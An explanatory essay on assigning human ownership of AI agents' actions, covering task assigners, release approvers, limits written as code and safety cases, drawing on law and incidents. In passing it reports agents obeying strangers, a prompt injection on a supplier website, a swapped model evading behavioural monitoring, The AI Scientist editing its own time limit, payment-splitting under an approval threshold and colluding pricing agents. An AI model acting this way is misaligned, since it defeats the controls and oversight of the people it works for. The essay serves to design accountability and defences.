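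The person who assigns the task is already the default owner in these contracts. Treude doubts that this still makes sense. The terms treat delegating work to an agent as another way of using a tool, so users bear the same responsibility whether they accepted one suggested line or left the agent to change a whole program. That was reasonable when a person read each suggestion as it appeared. Anthropic's terms already mention "actions" such as manipulating software, but they leave the risk with the user. Many developers also see these documents only when they open an account, since the products rarely display the obligations.

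The contracts are better evidence of what providers can get customers to accept than of who should own an agent's mistakes. They also bind only the provider and its customer, so a harmed third party may still have a claim against the provider under product-liability law. And they don't determine which person at the customer's company should answer for the run.

### A vague brief

Desai and Riedl give an example of how agency law handles loose instructions. At three in the afternoon, a manager hands an assistant a document, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the US Postal Service $75. The manager probably has to accept the bill, because the job was urgent, the manager set no budget, and a reasonable person could have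 thought that any common courier would do. Principals who give loose instructions are bound by the agent's reasonable choices within them, even if they regret leaving so much open.

The same rule works fairly well for agents. If a user's request were as vague as the lead agent's instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, it would be fair to ask why they hadn't specified a year. Only the user can write a better request next time, and making them own the result gives them a reason to do so.

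Treating the person who assigns the task as the owner works less well when the agent misses something that no competent assistant would. Desai and Riedl mention a hypothetical agent that buys a plane ticket to Japan when asked to order the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. A manager can leave "don't fly to Japan" out of the instructions because human assistants already know it. How much an agent can work out depends on its model and instructions, which the person assigning the task usually did not choose. That person could be at fault for giving an important job to an agent they knew was unreliable, but hardly for failing to tell it not to buy the ticket.

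### Beyond the brief

When a legal agent goes beyond clear instructions, the principal may have to honour the deal but can then try to recover the loss from the legal agent. If the agent is software, the person who assigned the task cannot recover the loss from it, so either that person or the outsider who dealt with the software bears the loss.

UNCITRAL's Model Law by default places the risk on the party that used the system. Under an optional article, however, the other party cannot rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If a sales agent instructed to charge full price offers a $4,000 machine for $2,000, a buyer might reasonably take this for a promotion, and the seller would probably have to deliver. If the agent offers it for $40, the buyer should suspect a mistake, and the seller could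 probably refuse. Some owners accept the loss without a dispute. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured the wrong prices the company's AI tools had quoted to customers and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

Task ownership is in one respect stricter than the law it borrows from. An employer can escape liability when an employee is acting on business of their own, such as a driver moving a friend's furniture. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will. On that view an agent has no business of its own, so the person who assigned the task is answerable whatever the agent does. Anyone the agent harms therefore has someone to hold responsible. The rule is much harsher on an employee who asks for a supplier comparison and whose agent deletes a database, because the employee answers for an action they neither wanted nor had any practical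 way to prevent.

### Someone else's orders

A legal agent must follow the lawful instructions of the principal and of people the principal has designated, so a human assistant who let a stranger dictate their work would breach that duty. AI agents do this less reliably. *Agents of Chaos* includes cases in which agents carried out requests from people with no authority over them.

If the person who assigns a task owns it, the stranger should own the harmful task in this case. That places the blame fairly, but the stranger is outside the organisation, may be anonymous, and has no duty to repair anything there. The agent's usual user is easy to find but never asked for the work. If the user is still held responsible, it can only be for leaving an agent running that would obey anybody.

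Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without access to a system tricks a program with valid access into misusing it. Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting the damage by granting sensitive permissions only for the length of a task, requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high, and cancelling permissions across the whole chain if an agent starts to behave suspiciously. A user of a finished product can do little of this, because most of it depends on whoever chose the agent's tools and permissions beforehand.

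## The person who releases the agent's configuration as owner

Every run of an agent starts from the model, instructions and permissions that someone chose when they released it. If the configuration is the unit of ownership, the person who approves a release is responsible for what that version does in every run, until they withdraw it or someone approves a replacement.

The approver decides before harm occurs, while they can still test the agent, remove a tool or refuse the release. The customer-service agent that makes 20,000 tool calls a day might need only one release decision a month. Tests can show the approver what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, which is roughly what they need to know under Thompson's standard.

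Passing a test is limited evidence that serious mistakes are rare. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 0.3% of tickets would still handle 1,000 sample tickets without one about one time in twenty, because 0.997^1000 is about 5%. After such a test, the approver can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which at 1,000 tickets a day could still mean three serious mistakes daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tickets without a serious mistake, and the sample would have to resemble the real work. An approver who settles for the smaller test accepts that risk on behalf of every customer and should be able to explain why.

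### Sponsors and blueprints

An organisation that wants to hold releasers to account needs a register of its agents with a name beside each one. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is one such register. It gives each agent its own identity, which an administrator or a program creates from a parent definition called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, the blueprint holds the credentials its agents use to log in, and the agents inherit permissions from it. An administrator can list every agent created from a blueprint. The security company Semperis explains that disabling the blueprint disables all of its agents.

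In Microsoft Entra, an "owner" is a technical administrator who can change an agent's settings and credentials. An owner is optional, but each new blueprint and agent identity must have a "sponsor". The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose, decides whether the organisation still needs the agent, and may have to judge during a security incident whether its behaviour was expected. An employee who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor usually becomes the sponsor automatically.

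Sponsors cannot change an agent's settings. They can disable the agent or delete it in a way that others can reverse, but they cannot turn it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which records a September correction to Microsoft's documentation. Letting a non-technical person stop the agent and do little else is sensible security, but it makes the sponsor answerable for an agent whose configuration somebody else controls. The sponsor would own the configuration only if the company added a rule that no version goes live without the sponsor's approval.

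Entra also accepts groups as sponsors, and every member of the group gets the sponsor's rights. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups. Having several sponsors helps when an employee leaves, but it breaks the RACI chart's rule of one accountable person per row. A company can keep the rule by naming one accountable person and using the group only as backup.

### Alice's agent and its model

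A register can name the right person without showing which version of the agent is running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* warns that someone could register an agent properly, let it build up a good reputation, and then secretly replace its model. The paper proposes cryptographic records that link the agent, its version and its human owner.

One record lists Alice as the owner of a trading agent, and a separate record gives the agent temporary permission to trade up to $50,000. Before a trade goes through, a program on a blockchain checks both records and confirms that the permission has not expired and that Alice has not revoked it.

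Another record describes the agent's version and includes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. If a regulator has approved version 2.1 and the record shows 3.0-beta, anyone who checks can see the mismatch.

A dishonest operator could leave the record alone and change only the model. During operation, the scheme monitors the model's behaviour rather than rechecking its weights, which the operator would have to disclose. It compares measures such as response time and refusal rate with a baseline and flags any that moves too far. In the paper's example, a model that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220. The cause could be a swapped model or a busy server. The paper acknowledges that a replacement escapes detection if it stays within the tolerance on every measure.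 Such a model could pick worse trades while refusing the usual share at the usual speed.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, aim for a stricter check. They derive the agent's identifier from its program code and use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify a calculation without seeing its private data. The proof shows that the running program matches the registered identifier, so altered code would fail. A biometric check ties the agent to its human operator. But many agents send requests to a model on a vendor's servers, and the vendor could presumably change that model while the agent's own program stays the same.

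### Authorising a trading algorithm

Trading software makes decisions too quickly for a person to approve each order, so investment firms already have a person approve the software at release. Under Article 5(2) of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm that leads to the execution of orders. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU.

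To inform the designated person's decision, the firm must have a method for testing that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and allows staff to switch it off when necessary. It must run these tests away from the live system. For each material change to the software, it must record when the change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The firm must also set limits on orders before deployment, a separate duty that could have a different owner.

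Under the regulation, the firm remains fully responsible for testing even when an approver is named. Naming one gives investigators someone to question about the decision. Any personal consequences for the approver would have to come from the firm or from other rules.

The regulation does not define a substantial update. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes one as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they change how an algorithm sets prices, use it in a new market, replace an outside supplier or data feed, or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

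### Knight Capital's release

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital processed 212 small customer orders and made more than four million trades from them in about 45 minutes, losing over $460 million. The customers had asked for nothing unusual, so an inquiry that treated whoever assigned the task as the owner would investigate people who had done nothing wrong.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the failure built up over nine years. Knight's order router took each customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the markets to fill it. A feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another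 part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg now, it would keep sending child orders even after filling the parent order.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required such a check.

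When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which sent child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

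An approver who reviewed only the new code might have found nothing wrong, because it worked wherever Knight installed it. The failure happened because Knight left Power Peg in place, moved its counter without a retest, reused its setting, and released the new code without checking every server. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the events of that day, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. The owner of a release therefore has to answer for the whole installed system, including remnants that predate their ownership. For an agent, those might be an unused tool or an old instruction in a shared file.

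The attempted fix shows that rolling back to the previous version is also a release, and it can be dangerous. Somebody needs to test the rollback before the new version goes live, or have the authority to disconnect the system. Knight had no clear guidance on when its technical staff should disconnect it.

In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed an annual certificate under the SEC's market access rule, but certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The chief executive did not notice the error. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

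### The person in the driving seat

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. It must define a type so that the same safety assessment applies to every vehicle in it, much as one approval of a configuration covers every copy of an agent. The authorisation specifies where and in what conditions the vehicle can drive itself.

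Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the safety and legal standard, so its duty lasts beyond release. It should be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. The authorisation takes effect only when it appears in a public register, which also records the responsible entity. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the government can order the entity to prevent similar ones or compensate people who suffered a loss. The government can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

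Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence arising from how the vehicle drives itself. This immunity generally ends if the vehicle asks them to take control and they do not do so within the allotted time. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked vehicle that the person chooses to leave. Nor does it protect someone who tampers with the equipment so that the vehicle drives itself outside its authorised conditions. But the person keeps the immunity if the government withdraws an authorisation and they could not reasonably have known.

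The Act leaves the user responsible only for matters they can control, whereas the coding-tool contracts that Treude compared leave the user with most of the risk from the provider's product. Under the Act, a licensed operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board, so the company behind the vehicle does not bear all the responsibility either.

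Under the Act, regulations may require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information the company gives the government, but not for the driving. If the company gives false or misleading safety information, the nominated individual also commits the offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company that wants an owner for its agents could similarly make the person who approves them personally responsible for honest reporting of the test results.

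Nobody knows yet how well this scheme works. The government was still consulting on the safety principles in the summer of 2026, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A car also has a narrower job than most agents. For the comparison to hold, a release would have to state what the agent is for, such as answering questions about deliveries, and the approver would be responsible for that use. An employee who used the same agent to draft contracts would be more like a driver who had tampered with the equipment.

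### When an agent becomes a new version

Trading firms and carmakers can usually tell when they have changed their software, but an agent can change without the deployer doing anything, for instance when a vendor updates the model. This is a material change by ESMA's definition, because it may alter behaviour. A sensible rule would treat the updated agent as a new configuration that needs a new approval. The owner can test the update before switching if the vendor lets customers stay on a fixed version, but if the vendor replaces the model without notice, the owner is responsible for a release they did not make.

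According to ESMA, an investment firm that uses a supplier's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules. ESMA also expects the contract to give the firm access to test records and the power to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A deployer of agents could ask for the same terms, along with advance notice of model updates, though a small customer may not get them.

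Memory changes more gradually. The approver can decide what an agent may remember and for how long, but the contents accumulate after approval. Requiring approval for every saved note would bring back the problem of approving every step. The owner can avoid this through change control, which means deciding beforehand which changes need testing and approval. For example, the owner can run the same test tickets each month and require a new release decision if the results change too much.

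The owner has to compare the agent's current behaviour with that of the version they approved. Suppose the agent grants refunds on 4% of the test tickets at release, and its growing memory adds half a percentage point each month. If the threshold is a change of more than one point since the previous month, the agent never crosses it, even though its refund rate reaches 7% after six months. If the owner measures from the release, the agent crosses it in the third month. The owner still has to choose the threshold and the tests, and memory can change behaviour in ways that the tests miss.

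A third-party skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. Adding one can give the agent new abilities and expose it to instructions that the original approver never read, so the result should count as a new configuration even if the skill is small. If the deployer's staff add the skill, the existing owner can approve it. If a user adds it against the deployer's rules, the user has in effect released a different agent and should own what the skill causes. But an owner who lets users install any skill has released an agent that almost anyone can alter, and should answer for that choice.

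### Agents that last for seconds

A lead agent may create a sub-agent, use it for one search and discard it before anyone could register it by hand, so a person cannot approve each release. The usual answer is inheritance, where whoever owns the parent agent automatically owns every sub-agent it creates. Entra's blueprints already pass on permissions this way, and an organisation could pass on the sponsor's name in the same way.

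A sub-agent that inherits its parent's owner has a named owner, but that person may not have reviewed it. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent writes each sub-agent's objective during the run, so part of the sub-agent's configuration doesn't exist at release. The owner can still approve the models and tools available to sub-agents and test how well the lead agent writes their instructions. The release owner would therefore be responsible for the vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage if the lead agent often wrote instructions like it. Inheritance is harder to justify when the sub-agent belongs to another company, because the parent's owner may be unable to inspect or disable it.

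The same convenience encourages agent sprawl, in which agents multiply beyond what an organisation can track. ESMA describes a related problem with trading strategies, where some firms may group many instruments and markets into one strategy and others may claim to have thousands. Both practices make testing and supervision harder. A company that counted every temporary sub-agent as a separate configuration would have more entries in its register than anyone could review. If it instead counted all its customer-service, finance and programming agents as one configuration, a single owner would have to answer for work they could not understand.

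Agents can share one approval if the same tests support releasing all of them. Temporary copies with the same tools and purpose can share an approval, while an agent that gains access to payments needs its own. One owner can still have too many agents to review. Suppose a manager sponsors 300 separately approved agents and spends half an hour per agent each quarter checking whether it is still needed and still behaves as it did at release. That takes 150 hours a quarter, or about four working weeks. If the manager has only one week to spare, the company needs more owners or fewer agents.

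## The person who sets the limits on action as owner

When the policy is the unit of ownership, whoever sets the rules answers for the actions those rules allow and for any forbidden action they fail to stop. A manager who sponsors 300 agents may not have time to review them all each quarter, but a single rule can cover them all. For example, one person can choose, defend and change a $500 limit on what any agent in the company may pay without approval.

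The owner's work then grows with the number of rules, while the number of actions can grow much faster. An approver may spend 30 seconds on each tool call, but the owner can spend a week studying last year's refunds before setting a refund limit. If the customer-service agent may give one refund of up to $50 on each of its 1,000 daily tickets, it can refund at most $50,000 a day, and the owner can decide beforehand whether the company could afford that.

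Governments have long worked in a similar way, because no minister could personally make every decision that the law assigns to them.

### Acting in the minister's name

Public law starts from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again. Parliament chose who should decide, and that person should not quietly pass the decision to someone else. Applied strictly, the maxim would stop most government departments from functioning.

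The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had requisitioned a company's factory during the Second World War, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter personally. The court rejected the objection. *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* explains that the official's action was legally the minister's own, so no delegation had taken place. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* quotes Lord Greene's observation that ministers' powers are "normally exercised under the authority of the ministers by responsible officials".

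The minister still answers to Parliament for the department, including for the choice of official. Lord Greene said a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it would have to answer for that. The owner of an agent's policy could likewise be asked why the rules let the agent make a kind of decision it was not good at.

Some powers are so serious that only the person given them may use them. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions because the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland had not personally authorised his detention. A junior minister had used the power, which allowed the government to hold suspected terrorists indefinitely. Lord Kerr's judgment cast doubt on how far *Carltona* still applies, although the case will probably change little, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona* (2020). A company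 can similarly reserve its most serious decisions for a named person.

*Carltona* also assumes that the minister can question and discipline officials. An agent's policy owner has fewer such remedies if the rules turn out to be too loose.

### A letter without a decision

Governments also delegate powers formally, usually in a written document that states who may do what. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), the Commissioner of Taxation could cancel interest on unpaid tax and had delegated that power to a Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, could use some of the Deputy's powers in the Deputy's name. He believed he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than $75,000, but he had the authority to cancel the whole charge in this case.

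Joseph Pintarich owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. In December 2014 Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid that amount in full. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

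All three appeal judges thought Pintarich had read the letter correctly. Two of them still ruled against him because they held that a decision required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the tax office to honour.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought this idea of a decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used software to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the tax office normally acted this way and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. Otherwise an office could disown a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

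The majority's test creates a problem for anyone who wants to own an agent's decisions by setting its limits. If a decision requires a human mental process, a choice the agent makes within those limits may not legally be a decision, and the person it affects may have nothing to enforce.

### Deciding the rule in advance

Parliaments can close this gap by declaring that a computer's decision counts as an official's. Australian statutes contained 46 provisions for decisions by computer in 2024 (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*). Amendments that Parliament passed on 19 August 2026 go further. They let the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, arrange for computer programs to act under certain provisions (NDIS, 2026).

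The Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the law treats a program's action "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own, even when the decision involves discretion or requires the decision-maker to be satisfied of something. Pintarich lost in court over this last requirement, which is a mental element.

In return, the chief executive has duties they cannot delegate. They must make the arrangement in writing and take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what a person could validly do. For decisions that involve judgement, they must also issue a formal instrument that lists objective circumstances and the outcome for each. For example, a program might approve a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Any case outside the listed circumstances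 goes to a human.

The chief executive must be satisfied that the instrument reflects how they would decide. The mental process therefore takes place when they make the rule, and that one judgement covers every later case that fits it. This is a very strong form of policy ownership. Most agents' policies are weaker because they don't fix the outcome as the Australian rule does. A $50 refund limit, for example, leaves the agent to choose who gets a refund.

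Under public law, an official with discretion may adopt a policy but must still consider cases that do not fit it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the ministry refused a grant because its policy excluded items costing under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because officials had listened to the company's case, but said that an authority must remain willing to hear anyone with something new to say.

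Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman's warning that an automated system is unlawful if it stops an administrator from exercising the genuine discretion that a statute grants. They would generally not leave discretion to computers, except where automation clearly benefits the person concerned. The NDIS law partly addresses this objection by sending unlisted cases to a human. But someone with unusual needs could still match the listed circumstances for a refusal, and the program would not send that case to a human.

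Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one in September 2026. She cited the Robodebt scandal, in which the government wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing it money. The government is unlikely to support her bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

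### Rules written as code

A company can check each of an agent's actions against the rules before it takes effect, which no minister could do with officials. With policy as code, someone writes the rules as a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to use a tool, the program allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide.

For the customer-service agent, the program might allow refunds up to $50, hold those between $50 and $500 for approval, and refuse anything larger. It could also stop automatic refunds once they total $5,000 in a day, which would cut the worst day's loss from $50,000 to $5,000. If the program logs each request with the version of the rules in force at the time, an investigator can find out which rule allowed an action and who approved it.

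A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions is much weaker, because the agent may misread or forget it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, recommends access controls that make a forbidden tool impossible to use. Celantano's $75,000 limit was of the weaker kind. He obeyed it, but it did not restrict his legal authority. An AI agent is in much the same position when its instructions state a limit that its payment tool does not enforce, and it may be less likely than he was to obey.

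The drug company MSD is installing an automatic check of this kind at the gateway its AI traffic passes through, and plans to have it working before it allows its agents higher levels of autonomy. MSD also confines agents built into outside suppliers' software to those suppliers' own systems by default.

Code works well for rules about amounts, times and recipients, but badly for rules that depend on words like "reasonable" or "urgent". The company has to leave those judgements to a person or another AI model. If it chooses a model, the policy's owner is responsible for that model's error rate.

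### Permissions that shrink at each hand-off

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. If agents follow the same rule when they create sub-agents, no sub-agent can have a right that its parent agent or the user lacks.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks a lead agent to compare five suppliers and buy some samples. The lead agent creates a sub-agent to order one of the samples.

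| Right | Manager | Lead agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier files | All suppliers | Five suppliers | One supplier |
| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spend money | $10,000 a month | $500 in total | $100 in total |
| Time limit | While in the job | Until 5 p.m. | 30 minutes |

The supplier's website contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to order $400 of samples and email the supplier any quotes they hold from other suppliers. Even if the sub-agent obeys, the order fails because it exceeds the $100 limit. The quotes are safe because the sub-agent cannot read the other suppliers' files or send email. The lead agent has permission to do both, and might have sent the quotes if it had visited the website itself.

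Spending limits need more care than limits on file access, because spending adds up across sub-agents. If a lead agent with a $500 budget gives ten sub-agents $100 each, no sub-agent has more than the lead agent's budget, but together they can spend $1,000. The system has to deduct each grant from the lead agent's remaining budget, which then runs out after five grants.

IMDA also advises that an agent's authorisations should generally be non-transferable, which is close to the old maxim against delegating twice. A sub-agent should therefore receive a new, narrower permission instead of a copy of the lead agent's login. Current systems typically fix permissions in advance for a single identity, and often work poorly when agents create their own sub-agents or act for several people with different rights.

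### How Dayos sorted its tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, replaced its IT help-desk software with an agent that reads every internal ticket, then resolves it or sends it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos used these scores to decide how much the agent could do alone on each type of ticket.

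| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

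Dayos itself supplied this account to IMDA. The account reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so it is better evidence of how a company can set limits than of how well those limits work.

Whoever approved this scheme decided that 60 of every 100 tickets would need no engineer. That person can use the scores to explain the decision, and can move a type of ticket to stricter treatment if the audits go badly.

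But the agent also reads the ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is, so its judgement may affect which limits apply. An access request and a change to permissions can both let someone see more than before, but Dayos automates the first and doesn't let the agent do the second. An agent that mistakes a permission change for an access request could carry out a change that the policy reserves for people.

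Dayos accepts the risk on the simplest tickets because it can reverse every action the agent takes on them. But reversing an action may not repair all the harm. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back, but the impostor may already have read the victim's email.

### An action no rule foresaw

The policy's default determines what happens to an action its author didn't foresee. The action goes ahead if the policy lists what the agent may not do. If the policy instead lists what the agent may do, the action stops and a person can look at it, as with an unlisted case under the NDIS law. The owner chose the default, so they can fairly answer for it even if they didn't predict the particular action.

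A list of permitted actions is less strict than it looks if one entry is very broad. An agent that can operate a web browser can do almost anything a person could do with one. A $50 limit on the refund tool would not stop the agent from issuing a $900 refund through the company's website, so the owner also has to limit what the agent's account can do on that site.

The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. The AI Scientist could edit the code that set its time limit, and it tried to extend the limit that way. The owner of a policy should be responsible for letting the agent rewrite it.

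A strict default also makes the agent stop for harmless actions that nobody thought to list. If it stops too often, people will start approving requests without reading them, or press the owner to widen the list. Even so, policy ownership works fairly well for unforeseen actions, provided that the owner keeps broad tools under control.

### A permitted but foolish action

Suppose the customer-service agent starts giving $50 to everyone who complains, including people who only wanted to know where their parcel was. It reaches the $5,000 daily cap every day without breaking a rule, and after 30 days it has given away $150,000.

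Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. An AI model generally complies with any request that does not trigger one of its safety rules. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a slightly mistaken request because no rule forbids it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is doubtful enough to challenge or to refer to a person.

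The policy's owner can defend the $50 limit as sensible on the first day, but that defense is weak by the thirtieth, because the totals would have shown that the cap was reached every day. If policy owners have a duty to monitor how agents use the limits, they can therefore be held responsible for a foolish pattern of refunds. Owning the policy gives little basis for holding them responsible for a single foolish refund, which they neither chose nor could have noticed in time.

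The NDIS law lets its chief executive replace a program's decision in an individual case if it is not the "correct or preferable" one. Brennan and colleagues, who reviewed the May 2026 version of the bill, objected that only the chief executive could use this power and did not have to consider every request. They also expected backlogs. If a program made 100,000 decisions a year and 1% of them led to a request, the chief executive would have 1,000 requests to read, which would take more than twelve working weeks at half an hour each. They wanted ordinary officers to have the power too, which would give applicants a quicker remedy but spread the work of correction well beyond the rule's owner.

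### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a company requires approval for any payment above $500, and an agent has to settle an invoice for $4,800. It makes ten payments of $480. The agent may have split the invoice just because smaller payments go through, without intending to evade the rule. The owner can prevent this by also limiting the total paid to each supplier.

It is harder to add up what sub-agents can do with information. One may read customer records, another write summaries, and a third post to the company's public website. Each has fewer permissions than the lead agent, as it should, but together they can publish customers' addresses. To prevent this, the system has to mark the addresses as confidential when the first sub-agent reads them, keep the mark on anything derived from them, and block marked material from the website. The mark can easily be lost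 when a sub-agent summarizes the material in new words.

The owner also has to anticipate dangerous combinations of tools. Twenty tools can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, even ignoring the order in which the agent uses them. IMDA warns that agents working together can behave in ways that testing each one separately would not predict.

Some combinations involve more than one company. IMDA describes pricing agents at different companies that track each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this behaviour in simpler pricing algorithms. Each company's policy might allow every price change its agent makes, so every owner could show that their agent stayed within its limits, even though customers paid more.

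## The person who answers for a class of outcome as owner

The companies with the pricing agents could each have made one manager responsible for unfair prices. That manager would have to explain why customers paid more and put it right, whichever agent set the prices and whatever its rules allowed.

A company that assigns ownership by class of outcome lists the kinds of serious harm its agents could do, such as losing customer data or enabling fraud, and assigns each kind to one owner before anything goes wrong. The list stays short as the number of agents grows. A company with 300 agents might need eight such owners, and perhaps no more if it released another 300. This also covers harm that no single step caused. If three sub-agents together publish customers' addresses, an investigator may struggle to decide whose task, release or rule was at fault, but the person who answers for privacy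 breaches has to act immediately.

The owner of an outcome should work to prevent harm before it happens, because they can do little about it afterwards. Safety engineers do this work with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### From hazard log to signature

The work starts with a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong. Each entry records a hazard, its possible causes, how likely and how serious the harm is estimated to be, what the organisation is doing about it, and who must make sure that gets done. An entry stays open until somebody shows that the controls work. For customer data, one entry might cover an agent deleting the wrong database during a clean-up, and another might cover an agent overwriting good records with bad ones.

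The people who write the safety case then turn the log into an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something such as a test result or an inspection, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The top claim states what is safe, from which harm and under what conditions. The writers keep dividing it into sub-claims until each one is narrow enough to test. A good reviewer will look for weak evidence and for ways the top claim could be false even if every sub-claim is true.

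Some risk always remains, so in the last step a named person reads the case, decides whether that risk is acceptable, and signs. The signature should state the conditions under which it lapses, such as the company giving its agents access to another database. This person accepts the risk of one kind of harm across all the company's agents, while someone who approves a release accepts all the risks of a single agent.

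### A fragment for customer data

In an invented example, a company's top claim is that "agents will not cause unrecoverable loss of customer data", and it covers every agent that can change the company's live customer records. The chief data officer owns this claim and will sign for the remaining risk. Four colleagues own the sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Owner | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
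| No agent can delete both the live data and the backups | Head of infrastructure | Attempted deletions using each agent's login | Any agent login with the right to delete backups |
| Staff can restore whatever an agent deletes | Database manager | Restoration drills on random samples | A failed drill, or a week without one |
| Staff notice wrong changes before the backups expire after 30 days | Head of customer operations | Errors planted in test records | A planted error that nobody has noticed after 10 days |
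| The company's register lists every agent that can reach the data | Head of security | Comparison of the register with database logins | A login that matches no registered agent |

The claim that someone will notice wrong changes in time is easy to forget. If an agent scrambles customers' phone numbers and nobody notices for 40 days, every backup with the correct numbers has expired, and the data is lost even though each restoration drill succeeded.

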